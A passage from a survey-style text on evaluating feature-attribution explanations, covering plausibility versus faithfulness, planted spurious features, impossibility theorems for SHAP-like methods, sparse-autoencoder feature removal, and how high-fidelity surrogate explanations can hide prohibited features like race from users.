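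This reply gives people a role in evaluation without making them judges of which features are right. A reader can understand that a classifier relied on snow and still think it shouldn't have. Annotator overlap measures whether people approve of the features, so it isn't a good test of whether they can understand the explanation.

### The problem of blame

*Neural Network Attributions* (2019) describes why it is hard to judge an explainer by whether its attributions look right. If an attribution looks wrong to someone who knows the subject, the explainer may have made an error, or the network may have learned something odd.

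Suppose a panel of loan officers reviews the applicant from the earlier examples and marks debt and income band as the proper grounds for a decision. The first lender's model uses debt and postcode. Another lender's model uses income band instead of postcode, with the same weight. Both models give her a score of 0.88 because her postcode and income band are both 1. The table compares two possible explanations of each model. Comprehensiveness, as before, is the fall in the score when the listed features are set to 0.

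| Model uses | Explanation lists | IoU with the panel | Comprehensiveness | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| debt, postcode | debt, postcode | 0.33 | 0.88 | the model |
| debt, income band | debt, postcode | 0.33 | 0.48 | the explainer |
| debt, postcode | debt, income band | 1.00 | 0.48 | both |
| debt, income band | debt, income band | 1.00 | 0.88 | neither |

For the first lender's model, the accurate explanation has an IoU of 0.33 and the inaccurate one has a perfect 1. The overlap score is also the same for both models, because it is computed only from the explanation and the panel's marks. A low score can mean a bad model or a bad explainer. A high score is no more reliable, because a bad explainer can make a bad model look good, as happens to the judge who sees the convincing explanation.

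Combining the criteria in one number can rank an inaccurate explanation above an accurate one. *REFER* (2023), a method for training models to give rationales, rescales its scores for faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy and averages them. A plain average of IoU and comprehensiveness would give the first lender's accurate explanation 0.61 and the inaccurate one 0.74.

Comprehensiveness does separate the two faults in the table. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used a similar approach on real language models. They kept the 20% of words with the highest attributions, measured how well these words preserved the model's original score, and repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of words. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. In four cases where a gradient method highlighted words like "a" and ignored adjectives like "gorgeous", its win rate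 was 0%, so the fault was evidently in the explainer.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes classifiers trained to recognise clothing in images where, for example, a coloured square in the corner usually indicated the right class. Some explanations highlighted the square instead of the clothing because of a fault in the model. They scored badly against the clothing's outline but could do very well on perturbation tests, because the classifier did rely on the square.

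Another approach is to keep the explainer the same and improve the model. Before further training, the open models that Fayyaz and colleagues studied did little better than chance on e-SNLI. Training on the task raised the F1 between Llama-2's gradient-based highlights and the annotators' highlights from 35 to 47. The explainer and the annotators' highlights stayed the same, so some of the earlier disagreement probably came from the model. However, F1 may also have risen because gradients describe the model more accurately after training.

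The human annotations can also be flawed. When neither sentence in an e-SNLI pair implies or contradicts the other, the rules allowed annotators to mark words only in the second sentence. But judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other requires comparing both. If a model compares them properly and an explainer reports this accurately, the explanation will still lose points for highlighting words in the first sentence.

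### Scoring the same explanations both ways

*ERASER* reports agreement with annotators, comprehensiveness and sufficiency in separate columns and treats none of them as the main result. The table below compares the three explainers and a random ordering of the words on the same model, so differences between rows come from the explainers. Attention is the weight a model gives each word when combining the words.

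| Explainer | Film reviews: agreement (AUPRC) | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: agreement (AUPRC) | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

On film reviews, ranking the three explainers by agreement with annotators gives the reverse of ranking them by comprehensiveness. Attention agreed best with annotators on five of the seven data sets, but it wasn't the most comprehensive on any of them. An evaluator with only the human marks would have picked a less comprehensive explainer most of the time. The two criteria don't have to conflict, though, since LIME was best on both on e-SNLI.

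In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) found a trade-off between agreement with annotators and comprehensiveness. They compared explanations that list single words with explanations that link whole phrases, removing the same number of words for each type. The phrases agreed better with annotators, while single words often did worse than a random choice. But the phrases were less comprehensive, because they often included words that made no difference to the prediction. This is probably because people tend to mark phrases that make sense as a unit, and the model may ignore the extra words that complete a phrase. Sun and colleagues also noticed that some explanations emphasised prepositions, and left open whether the models or the explainers were responsible.

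Basu and Chakraborty tested three larger language models for a correlation between an explanation's IoU and its win rate across individual examples, using about 400 e-SNLI pairs per model. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With samples of this size, they had about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so a weak relation remains possible.

Their measure of faithfulness is also unstable. For one Llama model on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of 86% when the researchers deleted the other words and 43% when they replaced them with words from other examples. Noise in a measure pulls correlations towards zero, so although the result is good evidence that IoU can't substitute for this faithfulness score, it is weaker evidence that plausibility and faithfulness are unrelated.

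A stricter test is to raise plausibility deliberately and see what else changes. In its clothing experiments, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* compared two ways of using the object's outline in training. Penalising attribution outside the outline raised importance mass by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer matched the class by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies of the images with everything outside the outline removed raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but increased importance mass less.

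When the researchers combined several such methods for the coloured square, accuracy rose and the explanations highlighted the clothing more, but their faithfulness scores fell. The researchers suggest that the explanations had changed more than the model had, so they understated how much the model still used the square. They see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

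Chen, Zhang and colleagues also trained media-bias detectors to attend to the words that annotators had highlighted. They tested faithfulness by hiding those words, restoring the activity of a few attention heads (the components that pass information between words), and measuring how much of the prediction came back. They concluded that accuracy, plausibility and this kind of faithfulness need separate evaluation. However, their test applies to sets of attention heads rather than to the word scores they compared with the annotators' highlights, so it can't show which of those scores were accurate.

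When a language model writes a passage, there is no single class score to track, so *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a test that compares texts. The model runs again with only the highlighted input sentences, and once more without them. If the explanation is good, the first new text should be similar to the original output and the second should be different. On one measure of similarity, simple string matching and a version of LIME scored well because they pick input sentences that share words with the output.

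Plausibility is harder to score for such models, and some researchers leave it out. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) omits it because it is hard to compare an attribution that spreads credit over a whole text with one that picks out a few words. Readers may prefer either, and no agreed measures or large user studies show which is easier to understand.

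## Do attributions expose a model that relies on spurious features?

Researchers can test whether a suspicious explanation comes from a fault in the model or in the explainer by planting a spurious feature and arranging the training data so that the model has to use it. If the explanation leaves the feature out, the explainer has failed.

Planting a feature that correlates with the label doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a model that detects cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images, and more of its patients have cancer, so the model may learn to use the timestamp. But the model could also learn the medical signs and ignore the timestamp, in which case an explanation that leaves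 out the timestamp would be correct.

Their remedy has two steps.

1. *Reassign the labels.* Keep each image's label with probability r and swap it otherwise. At r = 0.5, the new labels are coin flips, and nothing in the original image helps to predict them.
2. *Plant the feature.* Add a watermark to every image whose new label is positive, and leave the others alone.

A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5, a model that classifies 95% of the test images correctly must be using the watermark, since guessing on 200 images would get at least 60% right only about 0.3% of the time.

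Zhou and colleagues then measure the share of the attribution, ignoring signs, that falls inside the planted region:

Attr% = Σ |φᵢ| for i in the region / Σ |φᵢ| for all i.

For an accurate model at r = 0.5, this score should be close to 100%, while a random explanation's score would equal the region's share of the image. The region has to cover every place where a planted feature might appear. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a model can recognise a negative image by the empty space at the top.

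### How much attribution reaches the planted feature

For images, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of easily confused bird species and trained 100 classifiers, each on one pair of species and one artifact: a blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, added noise or a watermark. About 70% of the classifiers had a test accuracy above 95%. SHAP did best of the five explainers, which also included LIME, but on average it gave only 69% of its attribution to the regions that accounted for nearly all of the classifier's success. Those regions covered 40% of the image, so this is clearly better than chance, but almost a third of the attribution still went elsewhere.

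Results varied with the artifact. Explainers usually detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, so they could mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, but developers most need help finding the ones that are hard to see.

When r is above 0.5, the model can use both the bird and the artifact, so it is less obvious how much attribution each should get. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to set a lower limit on the artifact's share. Suppose that r is 0.8 and the model is always right. Its accuracy would be 0.5 with no information, 1 with the artifact alone and at most 0.8 with the bird alone. The artifact therefore adds 0.5 if it is added first and at least 0.2 if it is added second. The average of the two is at least 0.35, out of a total gain of 0.5, so the artifact should get at least 70% of the attribution.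 SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but its attribution to other artifacts showed no such trend. The comparison is slightly unfair to SHAP, which divides up the model's output for one image, not its accuracy over many.

The text experiment used beer reviews with random labels. Zhou and colleagues changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The classifier was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on these articles. They made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weight, and the average over 11 training runs was only 10.3%. Anyone who read attention as an explanation would have missed the classifier's reliance on articles.

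Models that select a rationale before they classify did much better, and most of them chose articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, the articles matched the label in only one half of each review. One type of rationale model then often selected uninformative articles and missed informative ones. Its rationales included words that determined the prediction, but a reader couldn't tell which ones.

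Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a "dry run" before explaining the real model, by training a model that is certain to use a known artifact and checking that the explainer finds it. The artifact should resemble the one the developer fears, because an explainer that finds a watermark may still miss a blur.

### Birds on sky and dogs in bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) made the background a spurious feature by pasting every bird in the training images onto sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained classifier was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone.

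The study compared the attributions from 15 methods with an ideal map that assigns all attribution to the background, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. Against a second, more lenient map, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, with one of the SmoothGrad variants rising from 0.075 to 0.98. But the second map weights the background by the method's own attribution for the same background without the animal, so the score partly compares each method with itself.

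Zhou and colleagues also object to the ideal map. They trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate with the background alone, the animal alone, or both. The 97% therefore shows that the background is enough for a prediction, but not that the model doesn't use the animal. An explanation that attributes part of the prediction to the animal may be right.

The study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs with the model's predictions and attributions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One of the attribution methods was integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference image to the photograph.

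| Explanation | Median rating, normal model | Median rating, model with a spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

Two of the three methods helped people distinguish the models. Most participants noticed that the attributions for the spurious model were not where they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with median ratings of 1 or 2. They said they had relied mainly on that model's predictions, so visibly wrong predictions evidently worried them more than unexpected attributions did.

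### When the user doesn't know what to look for

The students in the husky experiment could see the snow in the photographs and knew it was irrelevant. A developer checking a medical model may neither see the spurious feature nor know that it is irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

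They first tested whether each model had learned the signal. They added the tag to untagged images that the model had assigned to other classes, and counted how many switched to the tagged class. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for each of the planted signals. They then made three comparisons using the same similarity score as before.

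- *Known signal.* Explain the spurious model on tagged images, and compare the result with a map that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- *Unknown signal.* Explain the spurious and the normal model on images without the tag, and compare the two results. A high score is bad, because nothing would alert the user.
- *False alarm.* Explain the normal model on tagged images, and compare the result with the map that highlights only the tag. A high score is bad.

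The table gives the results for the tag in hand X-rays, where the models estimated the stage of bone development. Guided backpropagation is a modified version of the gradient.

| Method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

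All four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the model didn't. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. Guided backpropagation did best in the first condition and worst in the other two, so testing only the first would be misleading. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to a user who knew about it.

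The middle column's scores for the first three methods don't quite show what Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the column, that attributions don't reveal an unknown signal. The study's rule of thumb is that a score between 0.2 and 0.4 means weak similarity, so the spurious model's explanations did look different from the normal model's. But a developer usually has no normal model for comparison, and two separately trained models can produce different maps for reasons unrelated to the tag. The stronger argument for the conclusion is that no attribution can highlight a tag in an image that doesn't contain one.

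Another 200 people then rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and a method that shows the training images that most influenced a prediction.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
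|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been warned, those who saw explanations gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only its predictions. The explanations made them less confident in the model but didn't lead them to reject it. The median fell to 2 only among TCAV users who had been warned, and TCAV requires the user to name the suspicious concept first. People shown influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, so their rating of the spurious model looks more like general caution than detection.

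### Searching the training data

A model can also make mistakes because a spurious feature is missing. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a patch in a training set of sheep and cows, and the model then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM couldn't show the cause in those photographs because the patch wasn't there. The researchers instead traced the prediction to pixels in the training images, and this method attributed more influence to the patch as the model came to rely on it more.

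In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) had developed this idea for text. Their method finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction, then highlights the responsible words in those examples. They first tried it on two artifacts that other researchers had reported.

Some film reviews include a rating such as "8/10", and a model can base its prediction on the rating instead of the rest of the review. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues replaced the ratings in 100 test reviews with the opposite extreme, 38% of the predictions changed. A rating was among the five most important words in 64% of reviews according to gradients and in 78% according to integrated gradients, compared with 1.7% for random words. For the combined method, the figure ranged from 48% to 99% depending on the version.

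The other artifact is a pattern of shared words. Models that judge whether one sentence follows from another tend to predict that it does if the sentences share many words. In the test pairs, every word of the second sentence also occurred in the first, so highlighting any of them would not show whether the model relied on the overlap. In the training examples, only some words were shared, and the combined method's top word was one of them in 38% to 81% of cases, depending on the version, compared with 17% for a random choice.

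The researchers also looked for artifacts that nobody had reported. In a model that detects hate speech, the attributions pointed to words and marks such as "you", "@", "!" and "white". Masking "white" changed 33% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, and masking "you" changed 14%, while masking a random word changed 1.8%. These tests confirm that the model uses the words, but people still have to judge whether it should. Insults are often addressed to "you", and "white" appeared on the list beside "trash", as in the insult "white trash".

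For a model that answers yes-or-no questions, the influential training questions often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Pezeshkpour and colleagues changed these questions to "Is X different from Y?" This should have reversed every answer, but only 23% changed.

Nine graduate students tried to find planted words, such as particular adjectives or first names, that a model had learned to associate with positive or negative reviews. They saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified, and they could type in their own texts to see how it responded. They identified 4% of these artifacts with influential training reviews alone, 32% with integrated gradients and 47% with a method that combines the two. They missed more than half even with the combined method, although they knew that an artifact existed and consisted of words, and the test reviews contained it.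 Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their approach is that it needs a suitable set of difficult test cases.

*UNMASK* (2026) adds a statistical screen between finding a candidate spurious feature and testing it. Suppose that "gift" usually occurs in positive reviews. The screen checks whether the model labels negative reviews as positive more often when they contain "gift" than when they don't. If so, "gift" goes on to a test with altered texts. The screen avoids the need to write altered texts for every candidate, but it requires some reviews that contain the word and don't have its usual label.

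### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better explainers may not solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods that share two properties, there is a limit to what any user can infer from the attribution scores.

- *Completeness.* The attributions are additive, measured from the model's average output over some reference data.
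- *Linearity.* If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The difficulty comes from the reference data, as the earlier lender's score shows. That score rises from 0.2 to 0.8 between debts of 0.4 and 0.6 and is flat elsewhere. If debts in the reference data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average score is 0.5. An applicant with a debt of 0.5 also scores 0.5, so her debt gets an attribution of 0, although a small repayment would lower her score sharply. Her debt also gets an attribution of 0 under a model that ignores debt and gives everyone 0.5. A third model gives 0.5 for debts between 0.4 and 0.6 and 0.1 for all others. Its average score is 0.18, so her debt gets an attribution of 0.32, although a small repayment would not change her score.

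The proof generalises this example. However the model behaves near the input, changing it elsewhere can give a feature's attribution any value. So for every model that responds to a feature near the input, there is another that doesn't respond to it there but has the same attribution for it.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence in terms of a test that uses the attributions to decide whether a model responds to a feature. Its *sensitivity* is the chance that it flags a model that does respond, and its *specificity* is the chance that it clears one that doesn't, in each case for the model on which the test does worst. They prove that

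sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Flagging models by coin flip gives a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, and flagging every model gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the sum is 1 in both cases. No way of interpreting SHAP values can guarantee better results than guessing unless the user knows more about the model or the data.

The theorem relies on two assumptions. The feature must be able to take a range of values around the input, with some of the reference data outside that range. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks do. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to linear models like the loan scorer, or to features with only two values, like the scorer's postcode feature.

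The theorem concerns worst cases, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that real training rarely produces such models. First, for curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 gives the wrong direction of change at least a quarter of the time for suitable reference data. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets and tested whether attributions could identify the features for which a small change has an unusually large effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

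The image result is less relevant to watermarks than it seems, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, and a watermark covers many pixels. Zhou and colleagues instead added up the attribution over a whole region, and SHAP did best of the methods they tested. Their success doesn't contradict the theorem, because their training data forced every accurate model to use the artifact, which a developer can't assume about an ordinary model.

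### Querying the model directly

A developer who already suspects a feature can change it and see whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this simple test can give the guarantee that SHAP cannot. Try n random values of the feature within a distance δ of the original, and flag the model if the output ever moves by more than ε. The test never flags a model that ignores the feature. If the output's slope is never steeper than L, the test detects a model that responds by at least ε with probability

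1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the same test needs about 20,000 queries to exceed 90%.

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested directly which models relied on the tag by adding it to inputs. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used a direct test, masking words. If the suspicious feature is known and easy to change, attributions add little to such a test. Unlike these tests, attributions can suggest features that nobody had suspected, but the experiments are least encouraging for this use.

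### Removing features inside a language model

Some researchers look for spurious features in a model's internal activity instead of its input. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the internal features behind a classifier's predictions and removes the irrelevant ones. The features come from sparse autoencoders, as in the GPT-2 experiment.

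One test used short biographies and a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. A screen like the one in *UNMASK* would not work on this data, because gender perfectly predicts profession.

1. *Attribute.* Estimate how much each internal feature affects the classifier's accuracy, and keep those with large effects. There were 67.
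2. *Judge.* Look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the words it makes more likely, and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, many of them related to gender.
3. *Remove.* Set those 55 features to zero.
4. *Retrain, if necessary.* Train the edited classifier further on the same data to recover lost accuracy.

They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the output matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

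| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed with the help of gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed with the help of gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

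SHIFT with retraining did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although nobody used balanced data to choose the features. Choosing features by human judgement also gave higher accuracy for the worst group than choosing them automatically from gender labels. As in the LIME study's word-removal experiment, the evidence is accuracy on new cases.

As Marks and colleagues say, SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the unintended signal in advance. But the people who judged the features did know it, because they had built the data set around gender. A fairer test of an unknown feature would use judges who had never heard of the planted signal, as the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues did. The autoencoders also left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and a person can't inspect a spurious feature hidden in that remainder.

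Later work has made the method more automatic and less computationally demanding. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the computationally intensive estimates of each feature's effect with a lasso regression on recorded activity, and reported comparable accuracy after editing a classifier. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for rare concepts and raised accuracy for the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5%. However, it selected features by their measured effect on gender prediction instead of by human judgement, so someone must already have identified gender as the problem.

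The same change occurred when SHIFT became a benchmark. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the procedure and scored an autoencoder by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

By this formula, the original SHIFT result without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of this test, called spurious correlation removal, in a suite of eight tests applied to more than 200 autoencoders. A program is given the spurious label and removes the features most closely associated with it. The test therefore measures how cleanly an autoencoder separates a known concept from others, and no longer measures whether a person could discover an unknown one.

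Even as a test of known concepts, this benchmark has serious faults. Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, tested the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) on artificial data whose true features he knew. With ten features removed, an autoencoder that contained exactly the true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 removed, better autoencoders tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. On a real language model with ten features removed, the score fell during training for two of four autoencoders. Chanin advises against using the measure at all. His results undermine comparisons between autoencoders based on this benchmark, but not the accuracy that Marks and colleagues measured on balanced biographies.

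## Can a high-fidelity explanation hide a feature the model uses?

A surrogate can agree with a model on every case in the data and still leave out the feature that decides the model's output. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved this and then tested whether such surrogates lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject.

The fidelity of a surrogate g to a classifier f can be defined as 1 − L(g, f), where L(g, f) is the expected share of cases on which the two disagree. The features can also be divided into three groups according to what a user wants from the model.

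- *Desired* features are ones that she expects to see, such as a record of missed court dates in a bail decision.
- *Prohibited* features are ones that she expects the model to leave out, such as race.
- *Ambivalent* features are ones that she doesn't mind either way.

A surrogate is acceptable if it includes the desired features and none of the prohibited ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani assume that a user trusts a model when its surrogate is acceptable and disagrees with the model on at most a fraction ε₊ of cases. The model is trustworthy only if its own features meet the same condition. An explanation misleads the user if she trusts an untrustworthy model or rejects a trustworthy one.

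### Perfect agreement through a stand-in

One example proves the first theorem, that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. A desired feature x₁ and a prohibited feature x₂ always have the same value, which is as often negative as positive. The model outputs 1 when x₂ is at least 0, and the surrogate outputs 1 when x₁ is at least 0. The surrogate matches the model on every case that occurs, so its fidelity is 100%. The user sees only the desired feature in the explanation and therefore trusts a model that uses only the prohibited one.

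Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, so the second theorem allows for imperfect stand-ins. Let g be the best readable surrogate of any kind, f₊ the acceptable model closest to f, and g₊ the best acceptable surrogate of f₊. If f doesn't deserve trust and

L(g, f) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊,

then g₊ misleads the user. Suppose that she demands 95% fidelity, so that ε₊ is 0.05.

| Term | What it measures | Close stand-in | Poor stand-in |
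|---|---|---|---|
| L(g, f) | how often the best readable surrogate disagrees with the model | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ε_R | how often the closest acceptable model disagrees with the model | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| ε_A | the fidelity to f₊ that a surrogate loses by having to be acceptable | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| L(g, f) + 2ε_R + ε_A | upper limit on how often g₊ disagrees with the model | 0.04 | 0.22 |

ε_R appears twice because the proof switches from f to f₊ and back. The surrogate g disagrees with f₊ on at most a fraction L(g, f) + ε_R of cases, and an acceptable surrogate of f₊ exceeds that fraction by at most ε_A. Comparing this second surrogate with f instead of f₊ can add another ε_R.

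With the close stand-in, an acceptable surrogate matches the model on at least 96% of cases, so it misleads a user who demands 95% fidelity. With the poor stand-in, the theorem guarantees only 78%, which leaves open whether an acceptable surrogate could reach 95%. In fact, none can. A readable surrogate is itself a possible model, so no acceptable surrogate can come closer to f than f₊ does, and f₊ disagrees with f on 10% of cases. A strict fidelity requirement therefore protects users when nothing else in the data can substitute closely for the prohibited feature. A user can investigate this by trying to predict the prohibited feature from the others.

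### Law students and a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested their account of trust on 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. The data covered about 32,000 defendants whom American state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009, with 37 features for each. The students first marked which features should and should not be used to predict flight or reoffending. Race and gender topped the prohibited list, while earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court topped the desired list.

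The researchers then built a model that used both prohibited features and neither of the desired ones. The model was a set of readable if-then rules, so that some participants could judge it directly, and it was correct on 83% of test cases. Each of 41 students saw either these rules or one of three explanations, along with the fidelity, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

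| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | shown | absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | absent | absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | shown | shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | absent | shown | 98.2% | 88% |

Students were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model after seeing the third explanation than after seeing the model. That ratio comes from very few students. The percentages are consistent with 8 of 9 students in the first group and 1 of 11 in the second, and if one more student in the second group had trusted the model, the ratio would have been 4.9. Still, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments.

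The second and third explanations are more useful to compare, because both are surrogates and their fidelity differs by less than a percentage point. Trust was 10% for one and 88% for the other, and the students' written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Most students who saw no mention of race trusted the model anyway, but there was no unwarned group, so we can't tell whether the warning had some effect.

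### The same error without bad intent

A high-fidelity explanation can hide a feature the model uses even when nobody intends to mislead. A fitting procedure selects the surrogate that most closely imitates the model, and when several are about equally close, the choice depends on chance or a preference for short lists. Rudin therefore wants to call surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that many surrogates with comparable fidelity often exist, and that they can make the same model look more or less fair. A company could choose the most flattering one on purpose or end up with it by accident, and an outsider would see the same document either way.

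Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. A surrogate is itself a model, so research on models with matching predictions shows how much the features a surrogate uses could differ from those its target uses.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares how SHAP ranks features for different models that make the same prediction. Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 data sets, then kept only the test cases for which all five predicted the same class, 68% of cases on average. The rank correlation between two models' SHAP rankings was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

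One of the data sets records American adults' incomes. For 200 people on whom the two models agreed, the logistic regression's top three features were consistently education, sex and age, while those of XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, were marital status, relationship and occupation. An auditor checking whether sex was among the top features would flag the logistic regression and pass XGBoost, even though the relationship feature records whether someone is a husband or a wife and so can stand in for sex.

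Some of this disagreement may come from the explainers, because Thackshanaramana used one version of SHAP for the trees and another for the logistic regression. Using LIME for every model, on five data sets, shrank the gap between like and unlike pairs from 0.26 to 0.08. In a control, XGBoost models with different random seeds had identical attributions, but this is weak evidence that only the type of model matters. XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, so the control probably compared identical models.

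Random choices in training do matter for neural networks. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks. The networks in each group differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training data, or which units were randomly switched off during training. For pairs of similarly accurate networks that predicted the same class for an input, they measured how many top features the two shared. Networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer top features than networks that differed in one of the other two ways, most clearly on tabular data. They caution that a low overlap isn't conclusive evidence that two networks work differently, because the overlap depends on the attribution method.

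However, *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) examined surrogates of a computer simulation and found that those with more similar predictions also had more similar SHAP values. This result may depend on the setting, because engineers can usually vary a simulation's inputs independently, so fewer inputs can stand in for one another than in court records. Even for simulations, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that equally accurate surrogates can give conflicting attributions for the same system.

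### Measuring fidelity on altered inputs

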